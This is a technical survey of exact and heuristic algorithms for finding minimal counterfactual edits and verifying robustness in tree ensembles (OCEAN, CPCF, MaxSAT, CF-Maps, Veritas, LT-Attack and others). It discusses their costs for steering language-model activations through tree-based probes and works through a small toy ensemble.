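*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduced OCEAN, a leaner integer program with one binary variable for each level of each tree. The variable records whether the path turns left or right at that level. A full tree of depth 5 contains 31 tests but needs only five of these variables, and one of depth 8 contains 255 tests but needs only eight.

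Continuous variables represent the flow through each tree. One unit enters at the root, and each node passes the flow it receives to its two children. At every level, the binary variable closes either all the left branches or all the right ones, so the whole unit follows a single path to one leaf. Parmentier and Vidal prove that the flow variables take integer values even though the model doesn't require it.

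The coordinates also become continuous. For each gap between neighbouring thresholds, a variable between 0 and 1 records the fraction of the gap that lies below the edited value. Turning left at a threshold sets the variable for the gap above it to 0, and turning right sets the variable for the gap below it to 1. The edited value is the lowest allowed value plus the sum of each gap's width times its variable.

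Each test appears in only a few of these constraints, so the number of non-zero coefficients grows in proportion to the number of tests. Coordinates that the trees never test don't add to it. In an earlier 2015 program by Cui and co-workers, the number of coefficients could grow with the square of the number of tests. On census data with 100 trees of depth 5, Parmentier and Vidal counted 18,330 non-zero coefficients for OCEAN and 163,605 for the older program. At depth 8, the counts were 127,755 and about 3.2 million.

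OCEAN's smaller program was much faster than the older one on the harder problems. On eight tabular datasets, again with 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN averaged between 0.5 and 3 seconds per L1 edit. The older program was slightly faster on the smallest dataset, but on the two datasets with the most numerical features it hit the 900-second limit, as did MACE, which solves a series of yes-or-no satisfiability problems. With 500 trees, OCEAN's slowest case finished within two minutes.

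Kantchelian and colleagues' binary thresholds make the squared L2 distance a weighted sum, whereas OCEAN computes it from the continuous coordinate values, which makes the program quadratic instead of linear. The linear-probe formula minimises L2 distance, so L2 is the natural choice for comparing linear-probe edits with tree-ensemble edits.

### Logical clauses and interval indices

Integer programming encodes the trees as arithmetic, although most of the constraints are logical implications, such as "if the activation reaches this leaf, then these tests hold". In 2025, Raevskaya and Lehtonen wrote the problem for random forests as weighted MaxSAT, where every variable is true or false. The solver must satisfy all the hard clauses and minimises the total weight of the soft clauses it violates.

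Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, set out this encoding in detail and extended it. For the toy, the hard clauses state the order of the thresholds, allow one leaf per tree, and tie each leaf to the tests on its path. For example, either C2 is inactive or u is at most 3. Four soft clauses express the wish to stay put:

| Soft clause | Weight |
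|---|---|
| u ≤ 1 | 1 |
| u ≤ 3 | 2 |
| v ≤ 1 | 1 |
| v ≤ 1.8 | 0.8 |

Raising v past 1.8 violates the last two, for a total of 1.8, which is the L1 distance again.

The label is easy to encode under hard voting, where every tree casts one equal vote. With three trees, a positive majority means that every pair includes at least one positive vote, which takes three clauses. Under soft voting, each leaf contributes a numerical score, so the solver needs clauses that add hundreds of weighted terms and compare the total with zero. Khouna and colleagues built the extension to soft voting using a standard translation, but the encodings become much larger.

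Their own method, CPCF, uses constraint programming, in which each variable has a finite list of possible values and the solver repeatedly removes values that cannot be part of a solution. Each coordinate becomes a whole number, the index of the interval that contains it. In the toy example, these indices are U and V. U is 0 for u ≤ 1, 1 for u between 1 and 3, and 2 for u above 3. V is defined the same way with thresholds 1 and 1.8. The index is enough to determine every tree's output, since moving a coordinate within its interval doesn't change which leaf the input reaches.

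The leaves become rules. Reaching A2 implies U ≥ 1, reaching B2 implies V = 2, and reaching C2 implies U ≤ 1 and V ≥ 1. The distance comes from lookup tables, whose entries under L1 are 0, 1 and 3 for U and 0, 1 and 1.8 for V. Switching to squared L2 changes only these entries, to 0, 1 and 9 for U and 0, 1 and 3.24 for V.

Suppose the solver has found the edit that raises v past 1.8 and is searching for one with a lower objective value. U = 2 adds 3 to the objective and V = 2 adds 1.8, so the solver rules out both. Without V = 2, tree B must stay negative, so the total can be positive only if trees A and C are both positive. Tree A is positive only if U ≥ 1. With U = 2 ruled out, tree C can be positive only at C2, which requires V ≥ 1. Together these add 2 to the objective, which is more than 1.8, so the solver has proved the edit optimal without guessing any values.

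### Which solver wins

Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF, OCEAN, MaxSAT and MACE on ten tabular datasets, using hard-voting random forests, soft-voting random forests and XGBoost. The ensembles had 100 trees of depth 5 by default. For each ensemble type, they computed 2,500 minimal L1 edits per method, with a limit of 900 seconds per edit. They skipped MACE on XGBoost because MACE doesn't support it.

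MaxSAT was fastest on hard-voting forests. CPCF did best on the other two ensemble types and proved almost every edit optimal. MACE was far behind on all three. scikit-learn's forests and XGBoost both use soft voting, so CPCF does best on a probe trained with either.

For soft-voting forests, the paper gives the median time per edit. These are six of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Features after encoding | Of these, numerical | CPCF (seconds) | OCEAN (seconds) |
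|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Seeds | 7 | 7 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| Phishing | 30 | 0 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Adult | 41 | 2 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Spambase | 57 | 57 | 11.6 | 61.9 |
| Online News | 59 | 37 | 6.3 | 41.9 |

The number of features doesn't predict solving time well. OCEAN took about three times as long on Seeds, which has seven features, as on Phishing, which has 30. A yes-or-no feature has only one possible threshold, while a numerical feature can have a different threshold in every tree that tests it. Activations are all numerical, so Spambase is probably the most similar to them of the ten datasets, and it was the slowest for both methods.

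OCEAN's 62 seconds on Spambase is much longer than the 2.7 seconds that Parmentier and Vidal reported. The machines and solver tolerances differed, and the newer figure also includes the time to build the program before the solver starts, which Khouna and colleagues say earlier work usually left out. Without that building time, OCEAN and CPCF performed very similarly on soft-voting ensembles. This weakens the case for CPCF in steering, where the ensemble stays the same from one activation to the next, so one could build the program once and then change only the distance and the target label.

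Khouna and colleagues tested scaling by varying the depth from 3 to 8 with 100 trees, and the number of trees from 10 to 500 at depth 5. On soft-voting forests and XGBoost, CPCF's time grew substantially more slowly than OCEAN's as either increased. MaxSAT was faster on hard-voting forests over much of the range, though CPCF scaled better with the number of trees. CPCF was also faster than OCEAN under L0, L1 and L2 on every dataset. The gap was widest on datasets with many numerical features under L2, where OCEAN has to solve a quadratic program.

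When the time limit is too short to prove an edit optimal, CPCF and OCEAN still return the best edit found, with a lower bound on the optimal distance. CPCF usually found good edits sooner. The MaxSAT version returns only its final solution, according to OCEAN's *Weighted MaxSAT Backend*, a documentation page for a software library that implements all three approaches.

OCEAN restricts the choice of distance. Its *Overview* lists L1 and L2 for the integer program, only L1 for MaxSAT, and any Lp norm with integer p ≥ 1 for the constraint program. The constraint program runs on free software. None of the three supports L-infinity, but Kantchelian and colleagues' program can still be used for that. The integer and constraint programs also accept a condition that keeps the edit near the training data, though this takes some extra time.

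The margin that carries a coordinate over its threshold can also be too small for the model's number format. Kantchelian and colleagues used 0.0001, and OCEAN's *Mathematical Model* gives 0.000001 for the integer program. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are almost 0.008 apart. Rounding an edited activation to this format can erase the margin and undo the flip. The margin has to be at least as wide as the spacing, and rerunning the probe on the rounded activation is a useful check that the flip survived.

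### One edit per token

Steering usually requires an edit for every token the model generates. At CPCF's median time on Spambase, the edits for a 200-token reply would take about 39 minutes. At these speeds, exact solving is better suited to studying a few chosen activations than to live steering.

In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) do most of the computation in advance. Their method, CF-Maps, converts the whole ensemble into non-overlapping boxes, each with a single label, and stores them in a search tree that groups nearby boxes. For each new input, it still finds an exactly minimal edit by searching for the nearest box with the other label, skipping any group that is further away than the best box found so far.

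On five tabular datasets with 100 trees of depth 5, preparation took 0.2 seconds to about nine minutes. Computing 1,000 edits then took 1.4 to 45 seconds, compared with ten minutes to twelve hours for OCEAN. A variant that needs less computation stops after a set number of boxes and marks the rest of the space as unresolved. If the nearest known box is no further away than the nearest unresolved region, its edit is guaranteed to be optimal. With a limit of one million boxes, this condition held for every edit tested, even with 1,000 trees of depth 10.

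Those datasets have few features, and CF-Maps depends on that more than the solvers do. A single threshold on each of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 coordinates divides the space into 2³⁵⁸⁴ cells. Merging neighbouring cells with the same label reduces the count, but probably still leaves too many to store. The budgeted variant would still return valid edits, though perhaps with very loose bounds.

### From 59 features to thousands of coordinates

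The solver-based programs do not list the regions, so their size depends mainly on the trees. Kantamneni and colleagues' largest XGBoost probe, for example, has 250 trees of depth 5, with up to 7,750 tests and 8,000 leaves in total.

| Formulation | Discrete variables for that probe | What makes the program grow |
|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | up to 7,750 binary | distinct thresholds and leaves |
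| OCEAN | 1,250 binary | trees × depth for the binary variables, tests for the rest |
| MaxSAT | up to 15,750 true-or-false, before the label clauses | thresholds, leaves and the precision of the scores |
| CPCF | up to 3,584 interval indices and 8,000 leaf choices | coordinates that some tree tests, and leaves |

Only CPCF depends directly on dimension, and a coordinate that no tree tests can be ignored there because it has only one interval. The benchmark went up to 500 trees of depth 5, or 15,500 tests, so by this measure the probe is well within the range already covered.

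The probe averages only about two tests per coordinate of the residual stream, though, while the default ensemble on Spambase has up to 3,100 tests on 57 coordinates, or about 54 each. Fewer tests per coordinate means fewer conflicts between trees. If no two trees test the same coordinate, every leaf tuple is valid, and the L1 or L2 problem is to pick one leaf per tree so that the scores reach the required total with the smallest total change to the activation. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is still NP-hard but usually manageable in practice.

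Real probes won't be that simple, because boosting repeatedly splits on the most informative coordinates. Activations may also spread a concept thinly over many coordinates. An ensemble could then have a huge number of edits of nearly the same length, and the solver would have to rule out each group of them to prove that one is the shortest. It might then find a good edit quickly but spend most of its time on the proof.

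The handwriting experiment is the nearest evidence at higher dimension, with 784 pixels and up to 15,000 tests in the boosted ensemble that Gurobi solved. Pixels are easier than activations in one respect, because they take at most 256 shades of grey and many thresholds coincide. The ensemble that Gurobi failed to solve had the same number of pixels and trees, but it was two levels deeper, which allows about four times as many tests, and it was trained with a method designed to remove short edits. We can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed to the failure. Ordinary probes aren't trained that way, which is some reason to expect the solver to do better on them. There appear to be no published solver times for trees fitted to a language model's activations, although measuring them would take only saved activations and existing software.

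## Robustness verification and search over regions

An exact solver often finds a short edit early and then spends most of its time proving that no shorter one exists. Robustness verification concentrates on the proof: a verifier tries to prove that no change within a given radius of an input flips the label. Researchers developed these methods to measure how easily small changes cause a classifier to make errors. For a probe, the same proof shows that any activation edit that flips the label must be longer than the radius.

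### Lower and upper bounds

A verifier can prove that a radius is safe, meaning that every point within that distance of the activation has the same label. A safe radius is a lower bound on the length of the minimal edit. The length of any edit that flips the label is an upper bound, however we found the edit. For example, if a radius of 1.8 is safe, an edit of length 2.0 that flips the label is at most about 11% longer than necessary. If the two bounds are equal, the edit is optimal.

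Most verifiers check whether a single radius is safe, so finding a distance takes a binary search, which tries a larger radius after a safe result and a smaller one otherwise. Chen and colleagues use ten search steps per input. They measure distance by L-infinity, so the points within a given radius form a box.

An edit's L1 or L2 length is never less than its largest single change, so a safe L-infinity radius is also a lower bound for those distances. The bound can be loose, because with 3,584 coordinates an edit's L2 length can be about 60 times its L-infinity length.

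### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues' algorithm verifies a single tree in time proportional to its number of nodes, however many coordinates an activation has, because it updates the distance as it moves down the tree instead of storing the leaf boxes. Each test narrows the interval of only one coordinate, so the algorithm updates that interval and increases the distance if the coordinate now has to move further. In the toy ensemble's tree C, starting from (0, 0), going right at the root means moving u by 3, so leaf C3 is at distance 3. Going left requires no movement, and from there C1 is at distance 0 and C2 at distance 1.

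Chen and colleagues represent an ensemble as a graph. Its nodes are the leaves whose boxes intersect the search region, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so a clique (a set of nodes that are all joined to each other) contains at most one leaf per tree. In an ensemble of K trees, a clique of K nodes therefore contains exactly one leaf from each tree.

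Every such clique is a valid leaf tuple. The edges only show that the boxes overlap in pairs, but axis-parallel boxes that overlap in pairs always have a point common to all of them. Rectangles at other angles may not, as when three long, thin ones form the sides of a triangle and overlap only at its corners. To prove the claim for axis-parallel boxes, note that in any one coordinate, each of the K boxes allows an interval of values. All the other intervals overlap the one that starts last, so they end beyond its starting point, and values just above that starting point lie in all K intervals. Because the boxes are parallel to the axes, we can choose such a value for each coordinate independently, and together these values give a point in all K boxes.

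The search region is also a box under L-infinity, so the same argument applies to it. If every pair of K leaves overlaps and each leaf overlaps the region, then all K leaves share a point inside the region. Verification then means checking whether the graph has a K-clique whose scores sum to more than zero.

The last step fails under L2, where the search region is a ball. In the toy ensemble, A2 and C2 are each at distance 1 from (0, 0), but the nearest point they share is at distance 1.41. A ball of radius 1.2 around (0, 0) therefore intersects both leaves but not their overlap. Verification with a graph built for that radius would still never certify an unsafe radius, but it could fail to certify some safe ones.

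Here is the toy ensemble again, starting from (0, 0), at two L-infinity radii:

| Radius | Leaves within reach | Valid leaf tuples | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A1, B1, C1 | 1 | −3 |
| 1.5 | A1, A2, B1, C1, C2 | 4 | +1 |

A radius of 0.9 is safe because neither coordinate can pass 1, so only the three starting leaves are reachable. At 1.5, both coordinates can pass 1, so A2 and C2 are also reachable, but B2 is not because v can't pass 1.8. Reachable leaves from different trees all overlap, giving four tuples with scores of −3, −1, −1 and +1. The tuple that scores +1 is A2, B1 and C2, whose boxes share the point (1.2, 1.2). The minimal edit is therefore between 0.9 and 1.2 long, and further binary search converges to 1, the length that the integer program also gives.

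### What the graph guarantees in high dimensions

For K trees with at most n leaves each and d coordinates, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes at most

min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)}

time. The first term counts every way of choosing one leaf per tree. The second comes from a theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, which limits the number of maximum cliques among m boxes in d dimensions to the order of (2m)ᵈ. Here m is Kn, the total number of leaves. When d is fixed, this term grows only polynomially with the size of the ensemble. For 250 trees with 32 leaves each and two coordinates, it is about 256 million, while the first term is about 10³⁷⁶.

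With 3,584 coordinates, the second term is above 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the first term is smaller and the guarantee is no better than trying every leaf tuple. For an ensemble of this size, the second term is smaller only if the trees test fewer than about 90 coordinates, and it is small enough to be useful only if they test two or three. Both terms describe the worst case, so real ensembles may be much easier, but the graph alone does not guarantee this for activations.

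### Merging a few trees at a time

The quickest way to compute a lower bound is to ignore the edges and add up the highest reachable leaf value from each tree. No valid tuple can score more than this total, so if it is negative, the radius is safe. If it is positive, the test is inconclusive because the leaves with those values may not overlap.

Adding a fourth tree D to the toy ensemble shows how this can fail. D gives +0.5 if u is at most 1 and −1.5 otherwise, so trees A and D always add up to −0.5. At radius 1.5, the quick total is +1.5, made up of +1 from A2, −1 from B1, +1 from C2 and +0.5 from D's left leaf. But no input can reach both A2 and D's left leaf, because A2 requires u to be above 1 and D's left leaf requires it to be at most 1.

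Merging trees A and D fixes this by replacing them with a single set of leaves, one for each overlapping pair of leaves. There are two such pairs, and each scores −0.5. The new total is −0.5 − 1 + 1 = −0.5, which proves the radius is safe.

The overlap of two boxes is another box, so merged leaves can merge again. Chen and colleagues combine trees into small groups, then combine the groups, and compute the total after the last round. Continuing until one group was left would make the total exact, but the number of merged leaves can grow exponentially. If they stop earlier, the radius they compute is still safe but may be smaller than the largest safe radius.

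Their main test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, and an ensemble of 200 trees up to eight levels deep, trained to resist small changes. They scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1. Merging groups of four trees gave an average safe radius of 0.253, compared with an exact value of 0.264 from Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program. The merging method took 12.6 seconds per example, including all ten steps of the binary search, while the integer program took about ten minutes. They therefore ran the integer program on only 50 images instead of 500, so the two averages are not over the same images.

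The total becomes slightly stronger if we also check that the chosen leaves of neighbouring groups overlap. With that check, merging only pairs of trees was enough to reach an average lower bound of 0.264 in 7.7 seconds. Dropping the whole-number requirement from the integer program instead gave an average lower bound of only 0.019 and took more than eight minutes.

Results on other datasets varied more. Across nine ordinary boosted ensembles, the average safe radius was between 66% and 100% of the exact radius. The largest speed-up was on HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features, where a 300-tree ensemble took 1.3 seconds instead of 68 minutes. The safe radius there was 79% of the exact radius.

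Kantchelian and colleagues' run on 1,000 trees of depth 6 did not finish, but the size of the ensemble is unlikely to be the only reason. In one of these tests, Chen and colleagues trained an ensemble of the same size and depth to tell 2s from 6s, using a different method to make it robust. The integer program took 91.5 seconds per image on average, although they only used L-infinity.

The search region can be any box, so verification is also useful for interpretation. For example, we can let one coordinate take any value and fix the rest. If the region is safe, no edit to that coordinate alone can flip the probe at this activation. Chen and colleagues used this test to map which pixels in an image of a digit could change its label on their own. By contrast, the usual importance scores for tree ensembles are the same for every input and guarantee nothing about any of them.

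### Veritas

Merging in a fixed order can waste computation. If we had paired A with B and C with D in the four-tree example, the total would have stayed at +1.5 after the first round, because the conflict is between A and D. Merging also produces no edit until the final round, so until then it gives no upper bound on the minimal edit. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) addresses both problems with an algorithm called Veritas.

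Veritas builds leaf tuples one tree at a time. It starts with an empty tuple and extends it with each leaf of the next tree that overlaps all the leaves chosen so far. Every partial tuple gets an optimistic total, which has two parts:

- the scores of the leaves already in the tuple
- for each remaining tree, the highest score among the leaves that still overlap the tuple's box.

The second part is the search heuristic. It is admissible, meaning it never underestimates what the remaining trees can add, because it considers every leaf they could contribute. Veritas uses the A* algorithm, always extending the partial tuple with the highest optimistic total. Once the tuple at the top of the list is complete, no other tuple can have a higher total.

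In the four-tree example at radius 1.5, the empty tuple's total is +1.5. Veritas then tries both leaves of tree A. With A1, the total is −1 − 1 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. With A2, tree D can only contribute −1.5, so the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Both totals are negative, so this single step proves the radius safe. On the original three trees, Veritas reaches A2, B1 and C2 directly, without extending A1.

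Whenever we stop the search, the highest optimistic total on the list is a ceiling on the ensemble's score anywhere in the region. If that ceiling is below zero, no edit within the radius makes the score positive, which gives a lower bound on the size of the minimal edit. Every complete tuple is a box of real inputs, so if one has a positive score, we can read an edit within the radius from it, which gives an upper bound. To find complete tuples sooner, Veritas multiplies the heuristic by a factor below 1, which favours tuples that are already nearly complete, and raises the factor each time it finds a solution.

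Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on MNIST, using models with 50 boosted trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 binary searches of ten steps each, with a limit of ten seconds per step. Veritas produced a tighter upper bound at every step, but this changed the final safe radius in only 15.5% of searches. In 99% of searches, it also found an edit whose size was within one grey level of the safe radius, which proved the distance optimal. It reached merging's best upper bound sooner in 98% of steps, and more than 1,000 times sooner in 59%.

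Random tests on four tabular datasets also compared Veritas with merging. Each test required finding the highest score an ensemble of 25 to 500 trees could reach when some coordinates had to stay within given limits. Veritas found the exact answer within 30 seconds in three to five times as many tests as merging did. The published version, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2021), reports that Veritas's robustness estimates are especially strong under tight time limits, which would matter for steering.

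These searches are easiest when few leaves lie within the search radius. In robustness tests, the label often flips within a very small radius. When a probe classifies an activation with high confidence, there may be no flip nearby, and a radius large enough to contain one could bring most of the leaves into the search. Robustness benchmarks may therefore underestimate running times for steering, where we often want to change an activation whose label is clearly not the one we want.

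### Probes with more than two labels

A probe might score a text on each of several topics and predict the topic with the highest score. To check whether the predicted label can change at all, a verifier can compare the current label with each alternative in turn. But steering usually targets a particular label, and Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) show in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine whether the prediction can be changed to that label.

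Their example is a small random forest that scores three labels from a person's age, height and body mass index (BMI). Suppose the target is label 0. For someone aged 32 with a BMI of 20, the scores at two heights are:

| Height | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| 201 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

Label 0 beats label 1 at input 175 and label 2 at input 201, but no input to this forest makes label 0 beat both at once.

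Pairwise comparisons still give valid lower bounds, because a target class that can't outscore one of its rivals anywhere within the radius can't be predicted there. The result is inconclusive when every comparison has a solution but none of those solutions has the target label, since the target may or may not be reachable. Devos and colleagues tested this on six standard datasets and a simple synthetic one. On the standard datasets, 7% to 30% of cases were inconclusive for boosted trees, and 9% to 27% for random forests.

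Their correction makes Veritas maximise the target's score minus the score of its strongest rival. For each partial tuple, the new heuristic adds the highest scores the target can still get and the lowest scores each rival can still get. The result never underestimates the final margin, so the search remains exact given enough time. The search took about a second or less per case on average, but Devos and colleagues kept the ensembles small to avoid timeouts. With boosted trees, it was much slower than the pairwise method on most datasets because it considers every label's trees together instead of two labels' at a time.

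### Searching a map of labelled boxes

Verification starts from scratch for each activation, whereas CF-Maps converts the ensemble into labelled boxes in advance. Khouna and colleagues do this with an existing technique called born-again trees, which rewrites the ensemble as a single tree with the same label at every point. Neighbouring regions can merge if they have the same label, even when their scores differ. The toy ensemble's eight regions of constant score reduce to five labelled boxes:

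| Box | Label | Nearest point to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 1, v ≤ 1.8 | negative | (0, 0) |
| 1 < u ≤ 3, v ≤ 1 | negative | (1, 0) |
| any u, v > 1.8 | positive | (0, 1.8) |
| 1 < u ≤ 3, 1 < v ≤ 1.8 | positive | (1, 1) |
| u > 3, v ≤ 1.8 | positive | (3, 0) |

CF-Maps projects the activation onto the nearest positive box, which gives the same edits as the integer program. The same boxes work for L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, with or without coordinate weights.

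CF-Maps stores each label's boxes in a k-d tree, a search tree that records a bounding box around each group of nearby boxes. The distance from the activation to a bounding box is a lower bound on the distance from the activation to every box in that group. A query opens the closest group first. Once the closest unopened group is no closer than the best box found so far, the lower and upper bounds have met, so no remaining box can be closer.

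Khouna and colleagues tested this on the Pima diabetes dataset, where a forest of 100 trees of depth 5 produced about 4.5 million nodes across the k-d trees, but an average query visited only about 700 of them. Queries were slightly faster under L-infinity than under L1. With 1,000 trees of depth 10, queries on the same dataset still took about 13 milliseconds. At that speed, computing an edit for each token of a 200-token reply would take less than three seconds in total.

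Building the map is the slow step, and the result can be large. The diabetes map took nearly eight minutes to build and 3.2 gigabytes to store, although the dataset has only eight features. On the breast cancer dataset, which has nine features, mapping an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 took almost two hours. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble.

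The variant with a limited number of boxes does less of this work. To test whether a region has a single label, it adds up the least favourable reachable leaf from each tree, a quick total similar to the one Chen and colleagues use. If this total still gives the label, the whole region has that label. Otherwise, the method splits the region at one of the ensemble's thresholds and tries again, starting with the regions that contain the most training examples. A limit of one million boxes cut the preparation time from two hours to three minutes.

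Smaller limits gave longer edits on the diabetes data, and fewer of them were provably optimal. These are the ranges across forests of different sizes:

| Limit on boxes | Average excess length of edits | Edits proved optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66% to 80% | 0% to 1% |
| 100,000 | 4% to 9% | 43% to 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 100% |

CF-Maps can require more than 100,000 boxes for as few as eight features, so it suits a probe on a few selected neurons or features better than one on the raw residual stream.

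### Guaranteeing a whole region

A minimal edit stops just past a threshold, so another small change to the activation can undo it. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compute a whole region where the classifier gives the new label, instead of a single point. They define the region by dividing the coordinates into three groups: those set to specific new values, those kept at their current values, and those free to take any value.

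The algorithm makes two passes over the coordinates. In the first, it uses a solver to check, one coordinate at a time, whether the label can still flip if that coordinate stays at its original value. If it can, the coordinate stays fixed from then on. The coordinates left at the end are the ones to change, and the solver supplies their new values. In the second pass, the algorithm checks each unchanged coordinate to see whether the new label would stay the same for every value of that coordinate. If it would, that coordinate is free.

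The second pass can skip the changed coordinates because none of them is free. A free coordinate could go back to its original value without losing the new label, so fewer changes would have been enough, which the first pass has already ruled out.

Suppose the first pass on the toy ensemble starts with u. Raising v past 1.8 flips the label even if u stays at 0, so the solver might return v = 2 with u unchanged. In the second pass, the label stays positive for every value of u, so the result is "set v to 2 and let u be anything". If the first pass starts with v instead, the result is "raise u past 3 and let v be anything".

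The shortest edit under L2 raises both coordinates just past 1, and neither result matches it. The algorithm never returns that edit, because changing only one of the two coordinates would also flip the label. Its results are minimal only in that no proper subset of the changed coordinates would be enough to flip the label. A different edit can be shorter, and considering the coordinates in a different order can lead to a smaller set.

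Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on XGBoost models for 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features, using 50 trees per label at a depth of 3 or 4. It finished on all 3,755 predictions, taking 2.1 seconds on average, with a median of half a second. It typically changed one or two features and kept about eight fixed. On average, 58% of the features were free, and 0.2% of the results covered only a single point. They also tried to list every flip that changed the smallest possible number of features, counting each combination of intervals once. This reached the five-minute time limit in 428 cases, and one completed list had 17,697 entries.

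In an activation edit, we could adjust the free coordinates for other aims, such as bringing the activation closer to ones the network normally produces, without changing the probe's label. The fixed coordinates show what else the probe relies on when it gives the new label.

The method needs up to two solver calls for each coordinate that the trees test. A probe that uses all 3,584 coordinates of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream could need about 7,000 calls per activation, and each call is a verification problem that can be hard to solve.

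## Fast heuristic search for small edits

Heuristic methods search for a short edit without proving that no shorter one exists. This saves time, but a heuristic may find no edit, or one much longer than necessary.

### Changing one coordinate at a time

Besides their integer program, Kantchelian and colleagues give a greedy method for L0, the number of coordinates changed. At each step, it makes the single-coordinate change that raises the score most, and stops when the label flips.

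Finding that coordinate quickly is the hard part. A brute-force search tries a value on the far side of every threshold and reruns all the trees each time. For an XGBoost probe with 250 trees of depth 5, that means up to 7,750 values with 1,250 threshold tests each, or nearly ten million tests per step.

Symbolic prediction finds the same coordinate while visiting each node at most once. It runs each tree on a copy of the current activation in which one coordinate, not yet chosen, may take any value. At each test, the algorithm follows every branch reachable by changing at most one coordinate. At each leaf that requires a change, it records which coordinate must change, the range of values that leads there, and the effect on the tree's output.

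From (0, 0) in the toy ensemble, it records four changes:

| Leaf | Change needed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | u above 1 | +2 |
| B2 | v above 1.8 | +2 |
| C2 | v above 1 | +2 |
| C3 | u above 3 | +2 |

Effects on the same coordinate add up. Raising u past 3 also takes it past 1, which adds 4 points to the score in total. Raising v past 1.8 also adds 4 points. Either change moves the score from −3 to +1 and flips the label in one step. The change in v is much smaller, but the two rank equally in this method because L0 does not measure the size of a change. For an ensemble with n nodes, a step takes time proportional to n log n, including the sorting needed to add up the effects.

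This search misses benefits that require changing two coordinates together. If a tree gives +1 only when u and v are both above 1, then from (0, 0) raising either one alone has no effect, and symbolic prediction never reaches the +1 leaf. This is a drawback for a probe, because such interactions are a main reason to prefer trees to a linear classifier.

The method is fast enough to produce edits in bulk. Kantchelian and colleagues used it to make the altered images for the ensemble on which their exact solver could not finish. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each of 11,876 training images, for a total of more than 11 million edits. They also started the solver from a greedy edit and took the best edit it had found after an hour.

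### Moving into one leaf

Tolomei, Silvestri and colleagues (2017) introduced feature tweaking in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) uses the method because it is fast and can handle extra conditions on the edit, and describes it in three steps:

1. In every tree, list the leaves that give the desired label.
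2. For each of these leaves, compute the best edit that moves the input into its box.
3. Run the whole ensemble on each edited input, and return the cheapest edit that flips its label.

For a single tree, this gives the minimal edit. In an ensemble, the other trees may outvote the one that changed. The toy ensemble has four positive leaves to try from (0, 0), and only two of them work:

| Leaf | Edited point, just past the thresholds | Score of the ensemble | L2 length |
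|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| B2 | (0, 1.8) | +1 | 1.8 |
| C2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| C3 | (3, 0) | +1 | 3 |

Feature tweaking returns the move into B2, which is 27% longer than the move to the L2 optimum at (1, 1). The optimum is the corner where the boxes of A2 and C2 begin to overlap. It isn't the closest point of either box, so a method that searches one leaf at a time never tests it.

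In a larger ensemble, there may be no single leaf that yields a majority for the desired label. If 30 of 100 trees vote for that label, moving into a positive leaf of one more tree gives only 31 votes, unless the same edit also changes about 20 others.

### Changing one leaf of the tuple at a time

Zhang and colleagues search in the opposite direction. Their method, LT-Attack (for "leaf tuple"), starts from any input that already has the desired label, however far away, and moves it closer to the original. Each step works as follows:

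1. Take the leaf tuple of the current edited input.
2. List the valid tuples that differ from it in one leaf.
3. Discard those with the wrong label.
4. Move to the tuple whose box is nearest to the original input, or stop if none is nearer than the current one.

Suppose the search on the toy ensemble starts with u just above 3 and v = 0. The leaf tuple there is A2, B1, C3, the score is +1, and the L2 distance from (0, 0) is 3. Any small reduction in u loses the label. Raising v keeps the label but increases the distance. The search can lower u from 3 to 1 only after v reaches 1, where the distance is √10, or about 3.16. A search that moves along the boundary and accepts only improvements therefore stays where it started.

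LT-Attack compares the neighbouring tuples instead:

| Leaf changed | New tuple | Score | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 to A1 | A1, B1, C3 | invalid | none |
| B1 to B2 | A2, B2, C3 | +3 | 3.50 |
| C3 to C1 | A2, B1, C1 | −1 | 1 |
| C3 to C2 | A2, B1, C2 | +1 | 1.41 |

Changing tree C's leaf to C2 moves both coordinates at once, from (3, 0) to just past (1, 1), which is the L2 optimum.

Under L1, the same start leads to the same point, at distance 2, but the optimal edit raises v past 1.8 and leaves u unchanged. Reaching it requires changing the leaves of trees A and B together. Changing only A's leaf loses the label, and changing only B's increases the distance to 2.8, so LT-Attack stops with an edit 11% longer than necessary.

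Zhang and colleagues prove a limited guarantee about where the search stops. No valid combination of the leaves that appear in neighbouring tuples closer to the original input, whatever those tuples' labels, gives a shorter edit with the desired label. If several leaf changes together keep the label, the most favourable of them also keeps it on its own, so the search would already have made that change. The guarantee does not cover the L1 example because B2 appears only in tuples that are farther away.

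Running the search from several starting points reduces the problem. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the original input until the label flips, use a binary search to move the result back towards the original, and run LT-Attack from there. They do this 20 times and keep the shortest edit. When a run gets stuck, they try up to 300 small random changes and continue if one leads to a shorter edit. For a probe, the training activations that contain the concept would be natural starting points, and using them would avoid having to choose a noise level for coordinates with very different scales.

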